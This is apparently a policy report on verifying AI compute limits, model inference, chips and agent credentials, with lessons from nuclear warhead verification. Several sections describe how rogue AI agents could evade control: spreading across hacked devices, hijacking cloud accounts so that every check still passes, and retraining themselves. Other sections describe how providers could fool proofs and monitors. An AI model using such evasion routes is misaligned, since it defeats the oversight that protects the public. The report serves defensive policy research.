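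The EU has built an age-check app to the same specifications as the wallet, partly to test zero-knowledge proofs. In August 2026, EFF reported that the proofs worked only in a closed demonstration version, not in the app people were using. In *Technical issues with Age Attestation that make it a bad idea*, a letter to a parliamentary aide, Babenhauserheide (2026) points out that the specification says apps "should" use the proofs, not that they "shall". An app without them therefore still complies.

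A security researcher also bypassed the app with a quickly written browser extension that made it accept the same over-18 token repeatedly. The app therefore gave users less privacy than its makers had promised, and it did not reliably keep children out.

Peter Gutmann, a computer scientist at the University of Auckland, argues in *Anonymous age verification* (2026) that age checks are still worthwhile if they can be bypassed, because the goal is to stop as many people as is practical and solving half the problem would make a huge difference. That standard is reasonable for age limits, where every child who stays out counts as a success, but it is less suitable for AI agents, because an agent that finds a bypass can share it with all its copies.

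EFF also argues that an issuer could track every use of a credential. Iain Corby, who heads an industry group called the Age Verification Providers Association, replies that this depends on the design. He says that zero-knowledge proofs don't require a single issuer or a central system, and that a good design prevents the issuer from learning where people use their credentials. He recommends regular audits against international standards.

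Corby is right about the cryptography, but ordinary users can't tell whether an app uses the good design. Even a public project can release the bad one, as the EU did with its app. An audit would help only if failing it kept an app off the market.

### Do private checks lead to more checks?

A website that asks for a photo of a passport loses some visitors, has to protect the photos and may have to explain a leak. A proof that takes a tenth of a second and reveals one fact removes most of these problems, so websites have less reason to avoid checks. Vega also lets later proofs reuse most of the work done for the first, including when an AI agent presents them. EFF expects that people who now show a physical ID two or three times a week might have to prove their age to several websites and apps every day.

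More privacy doesn't help people who can't get a credential. Suppose 3% of adults have no suitable document or phone. If private age checks become so convenient that the number of websites requiring them grows from ten to 10,000, these people lose access to much of the internet, even if no data ever leak. *The limits of zero-knowledge for age-verification*, by researchers at the browser company Brave, names exclusion and new points of control as risks. Techdirt's *Privacy‑Preserving Age Verification Falls Apart On Contact With Reality* (2025) argues that the infrastructure will outlast the politicians who built it, whatever their intentions.

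The wallet's history supports this argument. It began as a voluntary way to use public services. *The eID Wallet still doesn't deserve your full trust* (2026), from EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, reports that many lawmakers now want to make the wallet compulsory for social media because they believe it solves the privacy problems of other age checks.

The counter-argument is that checking without these tools is often worse for privacy. *Zero Knowledge Proofs from Credentials*, by ISRG, a non-profit that develops internet security tools, points out that the simple way to check age is to have people upload selfies or identity documents, which may leak. Users in states that already require age checks can't choose to have no check.

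The effect of these tools on surveillance depends on what checks would exist without them. If cloud providers would otherwise log everything their customers do, as one licensing proposal suggests, a proof that a customer stayed below a compute limit protects privacy. But nobody currently checks what people run on their home computers, so even a privacy-preserving check that revealed very little would be a new intrusion.

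### Who controls the question?

The same equipment can check very different rules. A system that proves a training run used fewer than 10^25 operations can also prove that it used fewer than 10^21, without anyone installing anything new. A single H100 can perform 10^21 operations in about a month, so lowering the limit to that level would extend the rule from the largest AI companies to a student with one rented chip.

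There can be good reasons to widen a rule. *Beyond Training* explains that a model can make up for less training by doing more computation when it answers. A capability that would otherwise take 10^26 operations of training might take only 10^24. This gives regulators a reason to check how people use models, although the compute thresholds surveyed in the paper all apply to training. Monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring training does.

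A provider might have to prove that no request in a batch matched a list of forbidden topics. The regulator would get a yes or no without seeing the requests. But if the list is secret, users can't tell whether it contains only instructions for making nerve agents or also the name of an opposition politician.

The Clipper chip is a precedent for building government access into a security technology. The Clinton administration proposed it in April 1993 for encrypting telephone calls. Each chip had its own key, and the government would keep a copy in two halves, one at the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the other at the Treasury Department. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both halves and decrypt the calls. The National Security Agency designed the encryption algorithm and kept it secret.

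The plan had two relevant weaknesses. The same branch of government held both halves of the key, much as two agencies of one state hold the identities behind agents in the Chinese system. The access mechanism was also unreliable. Each call carried a block of data, protected by a 16-bit checksum, that identified the key police needed to request. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could try random blocks until one passed the check, which takes about 65,000 attempts on average. They could then use the chip's encryption while giving the police useless data.

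The chip was officially voluntary. But FBI documents that the Electronic Privacy Information Center obtained in 1995 showed that officials thought the plan would succeed only if the law banned encryption without such access. Few people bought the chip, and the government had given up on it by 1996.

A zero-knowledge proof about a training run differs from Clipper because it contains no key that could later reveal the weights. Agent credentials that contain the owner's encrypted name are much closer to Clipper, since whoever holds the decryption keys can identify any agent's owner.

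### Limits on scope

The simplest safeguard is a high threshold that exempts ordinary users. Baker and colleagues see their threshold of thousands of chips partly as protection against centralised power, although it also exempts small models that copy themselves between home devices.

A fixed threshold covers more people as computing gets cheaper. If the price halves every two years, a training run that costs $10 million today will cost about $310,000 in ten years, which a small company could afford. The law could require legislators to review the threshold regularly and forbid regulators from lowering it on their own.

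Publishing the code that checks the rule would let outsiders see what it tests for. They would also need to see any lists it uses, and any changes before they take effect. The EDPS wants websites to be required to show the wallet which data they are allowed to request each time they make a request. A data centre's software could similarly refuse any query that isn't in a public register.

Having several independent issuers protects people from being cut off. EFF fears that an authoritarian government could press an issuer to withdraw someone's credential, which would matter less if that person could get another elsewhere. But if 20 issuers share the forum's two million users equally and each credential names its issuer, each user is hidden among 100,000 people instead of two million. More issuers improve privacy only if the proof hides which one signed. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest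 requiring several parties to approve any penalty.

Expiry dates can apply to credentials, records and the rules themselves. If a credential lasts only a few days, websites don't need to ask anyone whether it has been cancelled, and the holder can prove in zero knowledge that it hasn't expired. But the holder has to return to the issuer more often. Babenhauserheide objects even to the age app's three-month renewals, because each one lets the issuer update identifying data about the user's phone. An expiry date on the law doesn't have this drawback for users. If legislators had to vote every few years to keep a check, its supporters would have to show it was still worth having.

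## How ready are the tools, and what would they miss?

None of these tools could yet hold a determined government to a rule. Companies already offer confidential computing, location checks and simple agent tokens, but designed them to resist weaker opponents. Proofs of inference exist as prototypes, while proofs of training and chips that need a licence are mostly still proposals. Even finished versions would cover only the computers and agents enrolled in the scheme, and most copies of a runaway AI would probably stay outside it.

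| Tool | What it proves | Largest demonstration | Added cost | Root of trust | State of deployment | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of inference | Committed weights produced this answer | A 400-billion-parameter model, texts of 1,024 tokens | 41 to 95 times the original computing | The mathematics and the verifier's software | Open-source prototypes | Answers that nobody checks |
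| Proof of training | A run stayed below a limit | Fine-tuning steps of a 13-billion-parameter model | 2 to 10% with spot checks (projected) | The mathematics and the network taps | Design | Runs on undeclared chips |
| Confidential computing with remote attestation | A genuine chip loaded approved software | Eight GPUs in one server | 1 to 14% for serving with suitable software, 11 to 32% for training | The chip makers' keys | On sale | Owners who tamper with the machine |
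| Location check | The chip is within a certain distance | Software covering more than 100,000 GPUs | Under $1 million over several years for the servers (estimate) | The chip's key and the landmark servers | In use | Who is using the chip |
| Chip licence | The licensor has approved this chip | None | About 0.5% of the chip's transistors | The licensor's keys | Design | Chips already sold |
| Agent credential | An organisation vouches for the holder | Billions of simple tokens a day | Under a millisecond per request | The issuer | Simple tokens in use, richer credentials in draft | Stolen, lent and bought credentials |

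Checks that take less computation generally require more trust. Proofs require the least trust, but they take a lot of computation and time to prepare. Liang and colleagues, who prove how well a finished model performs, needed 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters to commit to the weights. At that speed, committing to the weights of a 400-billion-parameter model would take 14 to 16 hours, but it would only have to be done once.

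### What treaties need and what exists

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms that he had found in research published since 2022. His scale has four steps:

- **Currently deployable:** working prototypes or products exist.
- **Near-term:** engineers still have work to do, but they need no fundamental research.
- **Requires R&D:** the idea is plausible, but nobody has a working prototype.
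- **Speculative:** there is a concept but no clear way to build it.

Where sources disagreed, he chose the more cautious rating. He then judged how well each mechanism would suit a national regulator, an agreement between two states, a treaty with its own inspectors, and voluntary action by companies.

National regulators have the tools that are closest to ready. They can already use cloud companies' billing records, and software can recognise AI training from a cluster's power use and network traffic. One such classifier was right 95% of the time across ten model designs. But nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against people who disguise their work.

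A treaty would depend on much less mature tools. On-chip meters, proofs of training, FlexHEG and hardware off-switches all suit a treaty well, but Ansari rates them as requiring R&D. A scheme requiring several governments to sign before a training run can start is speculative. The main exception is physical inspection, which suits a treaty and is available now.

Time is also short. The plans depend on nearly all advanced chips being made by a few companies, which lets governments require new features at the factory. Ansari thinks this leverage could fade by about 2032, or 2036 if things go well. On-chip mechanisms would take five and a half to eight years to develop and widely adopt. If work had begun when he published the review, they would have been ready between late 2031 and early 2034.

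These ratings are one researcher's reading of public documents, and secret work may be further along. He rated attestation of AI workloads as requiring R&D partly because confidential computing worked with only one GPU at a time, but Nvidia's newer chips have removed that limit. His concern about owners with physical access still applies.

### Checks on models in use

A second review by Ansari, from September 2026, covers 20 mechanisms for monitoring or controlling models while people use them. He compared the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud business. Another person independently rated seven of the mechanisms, and their ratings matched Ansari's on five and differed by one step on the other two.

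Fifteen mechanisms were rated as currently deployable, but this means only that a product exists. For example, companies can report test results for their models, but none signs those results cryptographically, so a regulator would have to take the companies' word for them.

Ansari also assessed whom each mechanism would stop. Thirteen of the 20 are adequate against an ordinary user with few resources. Seventeen are inadequate against a state that runs the model itself, and the other three offer only partial protection: attestation, signed records of an agent's tool use, and rate limits.

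Most of these mechanisms are part of a commercial platform, so a government with its own servers can switch off the filters and the logging. It can't easily forge a signature, but it might steal the signing key or compromise the company that holds it.

### The November proofs

Ansari rated zero-knowledge proofs of inference as requiring R&D, which on his scale means roughly five to ten years. He knew of demonstrations only for small models and thought the overhead was orders of magnitude too high for commercial use. Less than two months later, Anthropic published FlashProve, which works on a 400-billion-parameter model. By his definitions, "near-term" now fits better, because the technology exists and the remaining work is to integrate it and scale it up.

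The proofs would still only partly protect against a state, which could supply them for a harmless model's answers while running a dangerous model elsewhere.

FlashProve proves an integer version of the model, so an honest provider that serves the original can't always prove its answers. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that this failure can reveal information, because whether it happens depends on numbers inside the model that the proof should hide.

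Song's own system leaves the provider's model unchanged. It records intermediate results while the model runs, then proves that a random sample of them is correct to within normal rounding error. The system needs 315 checks, 105 for each of three groups, because the provider derives the sample from a hash of its own records and could keep changing those records until the sample missed the false work. This number of checks allows for 2^64 attempts. If the provider couldn't retry, five random checks would be enough to catch it 97% of the time when half the work was false.

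Even then, a provider could falsify just under half of the computation and still pass. Lowering that share to a tenth would take 2,073 checks and 6.6 times as much proving work. The largest complete model in Song's main test had only 0.6 billion parameters, and its proof took 450 seconds.

Proofs of training are further behind. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang dispute the common view that such proofs are impractical for frontier models, but their own design is still a plan. The November systems don't cover training, because they don't prove backpropagation.

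### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose six ways to check a state's large-scale AI work. They call these layers because a full version of each could check compliance by itself, and using several would provide backup if one failed.

| Layer | What it would do | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Record what each chip ran, for confidential checking | Gives the closest view of the chip's work | Insecure chips may need replacing, and the supplier may be dishonest |
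| Network taps | Compare traffic between chips with the declared work | Can work with existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Compare the chips' activity with the declared work, and rerun samples | Can work with existing chips | Small jobs can hide in the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report violations safely | Needs little new technology | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
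| Interviews with staff | Look for contradictions | Simple, with precedents | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | A state can do it alone | Other states can't easily check the findings |

The cryptographic tools belong to the three technical layers. Baker and colleagues expect that a cheater could still evade these layers until researchers solve many open problems. The other three layers could provide some assurance much sooner.

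People can also reveal things that nobody declared. Suppose 200 people know about a secret data centre and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. If only 20 people know, it falls to 18%. Whistleblowers are therefore much more useful against large projects than against a small team running a copied model.

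Cryptography makes insiders' reports easier to check. If an engineer says her company trained a model for twice as long as it declared, the company can deny it. But if the company had to publish hashes during the run, a verifier can demand proofs of particular steps without having to trust the engineer or see the weights.

Inspectors can also substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to check that none are removed. Inspectors could also limit the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips, so that each group can process users' requests but can't easily join a large training run.

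Suppose such a group generates 100,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, so it needs to send out about 400 kilobytes a second. If it were helping to train a 400-billion-parameter model, a full set of updates at two bytes per parameter would be 800 gigabytes. Sending that would take about 23 days at the same rate. The inspector wouldn't need to see code or prompts. But training methods that exchange data less often or compress it are improving, so the limit would need a wide margin.

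### What no proof covers

A state with a hidden data centre would leave it out of its declarations. Large sites are hard to conceal completely, since 10,000 H100 chips use about 7 megawatts before cooling, and satellites can detect the heat. But Ansari notes that power use alone doesn't distinguish AI training from other work such as climate modelling. The state could also divide the chips among ten ordinary-looking buildings.

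Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings. According to Ansari, fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced chips in 2023, so inspectors would have few places to watch. Inspectors would still miss chips bought or smuggled before the tracking began. Gaming cards, older chips and chips from countries outside the agreement would also need separate checks.

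Rules are even harder to enforce on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Nobody can recall these models after release, and a user can retrain one to ignore its safety rules, typically with less than 1% of the computing used to train the original. The changed weights would no longer match the original commitment, but this only matters if somebody asks for a proof. Ansari finds that when such a model runs on a home computer with no network supervisor, there is no shared system for monitoring it.

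If a rogue agent takes over a company's cloud account, every check will still pass, because the agent is using a licensed chip in a permitted country with a valid credential. The company might notice the higher bill. But if a server costs $20 an hour, running it for a month adds $14,400, which a company that normally spends $1 million a month could overlook.

A limit on training compute can also miss compute that contributed to a model indirectly. A developer could train a large model in secret and use its answers to teach a smaller one. The developer could then truthfully prove that the smaller model's training run stayed below the limit, although much of that model's ability came from a run that exceeded it.

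Finally, the limits themselves become less useful over time. Ansari estimates that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by roughly a factor of three per year. At that rate, a result that takes 10^25 operations today would take about 4 × 10^22 in five years. One server with eight H100s could do that in about five months. Baker and colleagues accept that verification can't prevent such models forever. They see it as a way to oversee the most advanced systems, so that others have time to prepare defences before the same abilities take little computing to reach.

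### How much of a rogue population would face a check?

Very few copies would, but those copies might have most of the computing power. In the TV-box study by Zhou and Freeman, fifteen boxes ran one copy of a 26-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a botnet of two million similar devices could run about 133,000 copies, with about as much total computing power as 40 H100s.

Suppose the same population also rents 400 H100s, with one copy on each. More than 99% of the copies are still on hacked devices and never face an identity check. But the rented chips provide 400 of the 440 H100s' worth of computing power, or 91%. If identity checks stopped the rentals, the population would lose most of its computing power but very few of its copies.

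At half a token a second, a difficult task that requires a million tokens of reasoning and writing would take 23 days. The copies could split up some tasks, but many tasks have steps that depend on earlier ones. Without large data centres, the population also couldn't train a much stronger successor from scratch in any reasonable time.

It could still do harm, for example by writing scam emails. A 150-word email is about 200 tokens, which one copy could write in under seven minutes, so all 133,000 copies could write almost 29 million a day. The copies might even retrain themselves. If training their model originally took 10^24 operations and retraining took 1% of that, the botnet could in principle do the arithmetic in about a week. Slow home connections would make retraining take much longer, but Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across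 continents at ordinary internet speeds.

The agents might also break into data centres instead of renting from them. A company's hacked AI servers would still have valid licences and locations, so checking those wouldn't reveal the intrusion. Keeping rogue agents out of large data centres therefore depends as much on ordinary computer security as on identity checks.

For models whose weights are still secret, preventing the first copy would be better. Scher and Thiergart suggest securing a data centre so well that the weights can't leave, then monitoring everything the model does inside. This wouldn't help with open models, or with weights that someone has already stolen.

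### How long will the cryptography last?

Some tools are more ready than others, mainly because a large quantum computer would break some kinds of cryptography and only weaken others. Nobody has built one large enough, but chips and records can stay in use for many years, and one could be built in that time.

FlashProve and Sable rely on hash functions. Finding an input that gives a particular 256-bit hash takes about 2^256 attempts on an ordinary computer. The best known quantum method needs about 2^128 steps, which is far out of reach. The proofs have a smaller security margin. Solberg calculates that each attempt at a false Sable proof has about a 1 in 2^103 chance of passing. Quantum search could in theory reduce the work of finding one that passes to about 2^52 steps, so a version meant to last for decades should make more random checks, even though this makes the proofs larger.

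BBS credentials and the older proof system zkLLM use pairings, a technique for checking relations between hidden numbers on elliptic curves. Their security depends on a problem like the one in the Schnorr example, where an outsider had to recover the exponent 7 from the remainder of 13 that 2^7 left. A large quantum computer running Shor's algorithm could solve this problem quickly, even for the numbers used in practice. An attacker could then calculate an issuer's private key and forge credentials, or make a zkLLM commitment match different weights. The attacker could also forge RSA signatures, including the blind signatures on some agent tokens.

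Petrie's chip-licensing design uses elliptic-curve signatures and stores the licensor's public key where nobody can change it. Anyone who worked out the matching private key could license every chip, and the damage could be permanent because the public key can't be replaced. Ansari notes that when cryptography built into hardware becomes obsolete, the hardware may have to be replaced.

The usual replacements rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Breaking these schemes involves solving problems such as finding the grid point nearest to a given position. In August 2024, the American standards agency NIST published two lattice-based standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for signatures.

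Lattice signatures such as ML-DSA are newer than hash-based ones, which date from the 1970s, so a chip that has to last many years shouldn't depend on ML-DSA alone. A licensor could add a hash-based signature. Standard versions are about 8 to 50 kilobytes, compared with less than 100 bytes for an elliptic-curve signature, but a chip that renews its licence four times a year can easily handle that.

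Anonymous credentials are harder to replace, because the holder has to prove facts about a signature without showing it, and quantum-resistant versions are larger and slower. A quantum computer could forge new BBS credentials, but issuers have some time to switch because it couldn't recover the facts that people hid when they used old ones. Random numbers mask those facts completely. Systems that encrypt the names of agents' owners using elliptic curves should switch first. If a website stores an encrypted name in 2027, anyone who keeps a copy could read it once a large quantum computer exists.

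## How have arms inspectors verified what they were not allowed to see?

Governments faced a similar problem decades ago, when they looked for ways to check each other's nuclear warheads without revealing the designs. Scientists built machines that measure a sealed container and show the inspector only a green or red light, and they rehearsed inspections with mock bombs. The machines worked in tests, but no treaty has put one into routine use. The largest project ended when its governments lost interest, and nobody has fully solved how to show that the object in the container is a real warhead. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* explains that past treaties avoided the question by covering missiles and bombers instead.

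### The information barrier

An inspector could use the gamma rays and neutrons that a warhead gives off to work out what it contains and how its parts fit together. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) forbids nuclear-armed states from helping others acquire nuclear weapons, so they cannot show a warhead's design to international inspectors.

An *information barrier* is equipment that measures a secret object and shows an inspector only a yes or a no. A detector records the radiation from a sealed container, and a small computer compares the reading with an agreed threshold, turns a lamp green or red, and then deletes the data.

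The host, who owns the warhead, must be sure that such a device leaks no secrets, and the inspector must be sure that nobody has rigged it to show green. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, call the host's check certification and the inspector's check authentication. Each side wants to be the last to examine the device alone, because the other could tamper with it afterwards. The inspector could hide a transmitter inside, and the host could wire the green lamp straight to the battery. The more the device hides to protect the host's secrets, the less evidence the inspector has that the green light is accurate.

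The computer can judge the object in two ways. It can check agreed *attributes*, such as whether the container holds more than a certain mass of plutonium. The thresholds needn't be secret, but any heavy enough lump of plutonium would pass. Or it can compare the object with a *template*, a measurement of a reference warhead. This check is harder to fool, but the template is secret, and somebody has to establish that the reference warhead is real. *Verifying the Authenticity of Nuclear Warheads Without Revealing Sensitive Design Information* proposes recording the template, or "fingerprint", from a small sample of warheads during a random on-site inspection. A state would then have to keep fakes among the weapons it relies on for its defence in order to cheat.

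### The Trilateral Initiative, 1996 to 2002

The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) spent six years designing an attribute-based system that would let the IAEA confirm that plutonium and highly enriched uranium from dismantled weapons never went back into weapons. Shea (2001), who ran the IAEA's office for the project, writes in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* that waiting until the material no longer held any secrets could have taken decades. The three parties examined every measurement method they could find and concluded that each might reveal secrets if inspectors saw the raw data.

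They chose an information barrier that would answer three questions:

1. Is there plutonium in the container?
2. Is it weapons-grade?
3. Is there more of it than an agreed minimum?

Gamma rays identify plutonium and its isotopes (forms of an element whose atoms differ in weight). Combined with a neutron count, they also give the plutonium's mass. Plutonium counted as weapons-grade if it had at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240. A sample with 93% plutonium-239 and 6% plutonium-240 has a ratio of 15.5, so the light turns green, and the inspector learns only that the ratio is at least 10.

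The system would not have shown that the plutonium came from a warhead. Shea's *The Trilateral Initiative* describes four levels of ambition, from accepting only material without secrets to following warheads from when they leave their missiles. The parties chose the second level, which meant accepting secret objects without trying to establish what they were. They also wanted to detect whether about 1% of the monitored stock was false or missing, and used this figure to decide how much to test. If 10 of 1,000 containers were false, inspectors would need to test about 260 for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

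The IAEA, the United States and Russia agreed to design, build and test the inspection equipment together, because none of them could simply supply its own. According to Mayhew (2021), in *Verification Is Possible*, if the IAEA had supplied the machine, the Americans or Russians would have examined it by undisclosed methods and might have rejected it without giving a reason or returning it. The jointly built machine would shut down if anyone opened it. Inspectors would test it on reference samples, some of which should pass and some fail, to check that it didn't always show a green light.

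By 2002 the parties had nearly finished a model agreement that barred states from taking back submitted material for weapons, and had essentially settled the arrangements for two storage sites, Mayak in Russia and Savannah River in the United States. They had not agreed on who would pay (one unofficial estimate was $10 million a year) or on when plutonium counted as permanently unusable. Their working group reported no technical problem that would prevent the inspections. That assessment was optimistic, because the IAEA still had no settled way to authenticate the machine.

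Politics ended the project first. A separate plutonium agreement between the United States and Russia had drawn attention away from it, and the new Bush and Putin administrations were less interested in it. In September 2002 the two governments declared the work complete. Mayhew thinks the project was easy to abandon because they had called it a feasibility study. American and Russian laboratories carried on without the IAEA and demonstrated a working prototype in 2009, but by then there was no agreement under which it could be used.

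### A mock bomb in Norway

Britain and Norway began a joint project in 2007, the first of its kind between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010) describes their main exercise, held in June 2009. To protect British secrets, the countries swapped roles. Norway played "Torland", which was dismantling a nuclear bomb called Odin, and British inspectors represented "Luvania", which had no nuclear weapons. The bomb contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium.

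Each country built an information barrier from a shared design. It ran on batteries and used ordinary commercial parts, which inspectors could ask to swap and take away for checking. The inspectors had to hand over their phones and watches and take notes on numbered pads, which the hosts reviewed. They closed containers and rooms with seals covered in glitter and glue. The glitter settles at random, so the pattern is hard to copy. The inspectors photographed each seal and later flicked between old and new pictures to spot any change.

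The barrier gave the correct result all four times the inspectors used it, and both teams ended with high confidence. But some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the vehicles were almost impossible to seal. At times the inspectors outnumbered their escorts and could have taken measurements unsupervised. A more fundamental problem, which the two countries call the initialization problem, was that the inspectors could not confirm that the object was an Odin bomb in the first place. Serial numbers and old records made this more plausible, but the hosts had supplied those too.

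A second exercise, in Britain in December 2010, went much worse for the inspectors and showed that the confidence gained in 2009 had depended heavily on a helpful host. Britain now played the nuclear-armed host, and its team was told to put security first and to answer requests instead of offering help. The Norwegian inspectors received no building plans and could not find out how the container was built. They could not rule out that the host might fake a radiation measurement, and they left without a suitable plan for future inspections.

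The partners kept improving the barrier. In 2012 they tested it on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland. They also wrote its software twice, once in a high-level programming language and once in low-level instructions close to what the processor runs, to see which version was easier to check. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) still describes the barrier as a research tool that would be challenging to use in a real inspection.

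### A zero-knowledge test for warheads

An information barrier records secrets and then has to protect them. Glaser, Barak and Goldston argue in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that this makes the equipment more complex and harder for both sides to check. They propose an alternative that never records the secrets, which they developed further in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014).

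The host shines a beam of neutrons through the object onto a set of detectors. Dense parts block more neutrons, so the counts form a picture, much like an X-ray. Before the inspection, the host secretly adds counts to each detector to cancel the picture out. Suppose a detector counts 100 neutrons when nothing is in the way:

| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrons that pass through a genuine warhead | 30 | 60 | 45 |
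| Counts the host adds beforehand | 70 | 40 | 55 |
| Total for a genuine warhead | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Neutrons that pass through a fake | 30 | 80 | 45 |
| Total for the fake | 100 | 120 | 100 |

The inspector sees only the totals. If they are all 100, she learns nothing about the design, because she could have written down those numbers herself.

A dishonest host could preload 70, 20 and 55 so that the fake also reads 100 on every detector. The inspector therefore tests two objects, a trusted reference warhead and the one in question. The host must prepare a set of detectors for each before the inspector decides which set goes with which object. If one set suits the fake and the other suits the reference, she has an even chance of mismatching them, and the second detector then shows 120 for the fake and 80 for the reference. A host who cheats this way has a 1 in 32 chance of passing five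 rounds.

Neutron counts vary at random, and this variation could leak information. If the host could add exactly 70 counts to the first detector and 40 to the second, only the counts from neutrons passing through the warhead would vary. The second detector's total would vary more because more of these neutrons reach it. After many repetitions, an inspector could work out the picture from the amount of variation. The host avoids this by preloading the detectors with neutrons too, so that the preloaded counts also vary at random and every total varies by the same amount.

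### The test with metal cubes

The 2014 results came from calculations. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues then carried out the test in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), using seven detectors filled with tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. The detectors contain no electronics that a host could tamper with or an inspector could use to spy.

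An arrangement of two-inch steel and aluminium cubes under an aluminium hood stood in for the warhead. The researchers added up ten exposures for each object. With nothing in the way, ten exposures would produce about 1,191 bubbles per detector.

| Object tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Same arrangement as the reference | All detectors agreed, apart from the expected noise |
| Left and right swapped | Clearly different |
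| One steel cube added | Clearly different |
| One steel cube removed | Clearly different |
| One steel cube replaced by aluminium | Borderline (P = 0.013) |

The P value in the last row means that a genuine object would give a result at least this unusual about 13 times in 1,000. If inspectors used that P value as the cutoff for rejecting objects, a state with 1,000 genuine warheads could expect about 13 false alarms. A longer exposure would help, because quadrupling the number of bubbles halves the noise relative to the total.

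Philippe and colleagues also calculated what would happen with ten objects, of which one is the reference and nine are fakes. The host's best plan is to prepare nine sets of detectors for the fakes and one for the reference. There is a 1 in 10 chance that the inspector happens to match them all correctly. Otherwise at least one mismatch occurs, and if the test misses it 10% of the time, the host escapes with a total probability of

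0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

Repeating the test with a new random choice lowers this to about 3.6%. The experiment was much simpler than a real inspection. It used no nuclear material, only one viewing angle, and neutrons of a single energy.

### Failed tests and missing references

A panel from Sandia National Laboratories reviewed the 2014 proposal and was more sceptical. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues point out in *Zero Knowledge Protocol* that the test shows only that objects are the same, so a set of identical empty containers would pass. The inspector therefore needs a reference warhead known to be genuine, and somebody has to guard it between inspections. The British and Norwegian barrier has the same initialization problem.

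An honest mistake can also reveal secrets. If a warhead sits slightly to one side, its edges show up as high counts next to low ones. If the neutron source fails, the detectors show 70, 40 and 55, which is a negative image of the warhead. The panel suggests shuffling the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles, so that the inspector can see that one total is wrong but not where. Even this might not be safe. Repeating the test is also slow, since a measurement could take tens of minutes to hours. The panel still saw much value in letting the inspector choose at the last minute, whatever detector the parties use.

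Later work made the comparison more precise. Each isotope absorbs neutrons strongly at certain energies, so slower neutrons with a range of energies can reveal whether someone has swapped one isotope for another. The resonance experiment used this effect. Its method hides the warhead's design by placing an extra piece of material, called an encrypting filter, in the beam with the warhead. The inspector can infer only the combined contents, and a filter with one or two kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium would make that information useless. An earlier simulation, *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena*, suggests that each measurement could take less than a second. But both methods need an authenticated reference.

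Other researchers want to track warheads throughout their lives, so that inspectors know where each one came from. *Nuclear Verification's Holy Grail* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2024) proposes "warhead passports" and sensors on the equipment that handles warheads. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a prototype, so far run only in simulation, in which a state commits to its warhead records and proves facts about them in zero knowledge. Such a system could make a declaration hard to change later, but inspectors would still need seals and measurements to tie a record to the object in front of them.

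### How the two sides gained confidence

MacArthur, Hauck and Thron combine several of these lessons in one procedure:

1. Both sides design the measuring device together, and neither may include a part that the other doesn't fully understand.
2. The host checks several identical copies for leaks.
3. The inspector picks one copy at random for the inspection, and at least one more to take home and examine.
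4. Both sides seal the remaining copies and keep them as spares.
5. They test the chosen device together and then use it.

The host can keep the used device, which may contain secrets, while the inspector takes apart an identical copy. Suppose there are ten copies, and the inspector chooses one to use and three to take home. If the host rigs all ten, the inspector will find out. The host does best by rigging two, which gives it a 13% chance that the inspector uses a rigged copy and takes none home. But rigging two also carries a 53% chance that the inspector takes home at least one rigged copy.

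These figures assume that she can recognise a rigged device and that nobody alters the chosen one afterwards. MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues warn in *Random Selection as a Confidence-Building Tool* that the second condition is hard to guarantee when the device is in the host's building, far from the border. Seals are therefore important. Building the device from small modules also helps, because they are cheaper to duplicate and easier to take home, although very small ones are easier to lose track of.

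Rehearsals exposed problems that were easy to miss on paper, such as the peeling seals. They also taught the British and Norwegian teams to distinguish trust in the other side's intentions from confidence in their own ability to detect cheating. The two were easy to confuse because hosts and inspectors became friendlier as they worked together. An American-British exercise in 2010 and 2011 showed how easily confidence could be disrupted, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*.

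Verification methods take so long to develop that the work has to start before there is a treaty. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Joint U.S.-U.K. Report on Technical Cooperation for Arms Control* (2017) describes how Britain and the United States developed and rehearsed methods together from 2000 to 2015. Mayhew draws the same lesson from the Trilateral Initiative, where the political will ran out before the equipment was ready.

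### Where the comparison with computing fails

Computers are easier to check than warheads in some ways. A verifier can compare two hashes exactly, without noise or misalignment, and can repeat a simple cryptographic challenge in seconds. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) also predicts significant similarities, including the need to protect secrets from inspectors and to count items that have civilian uses.

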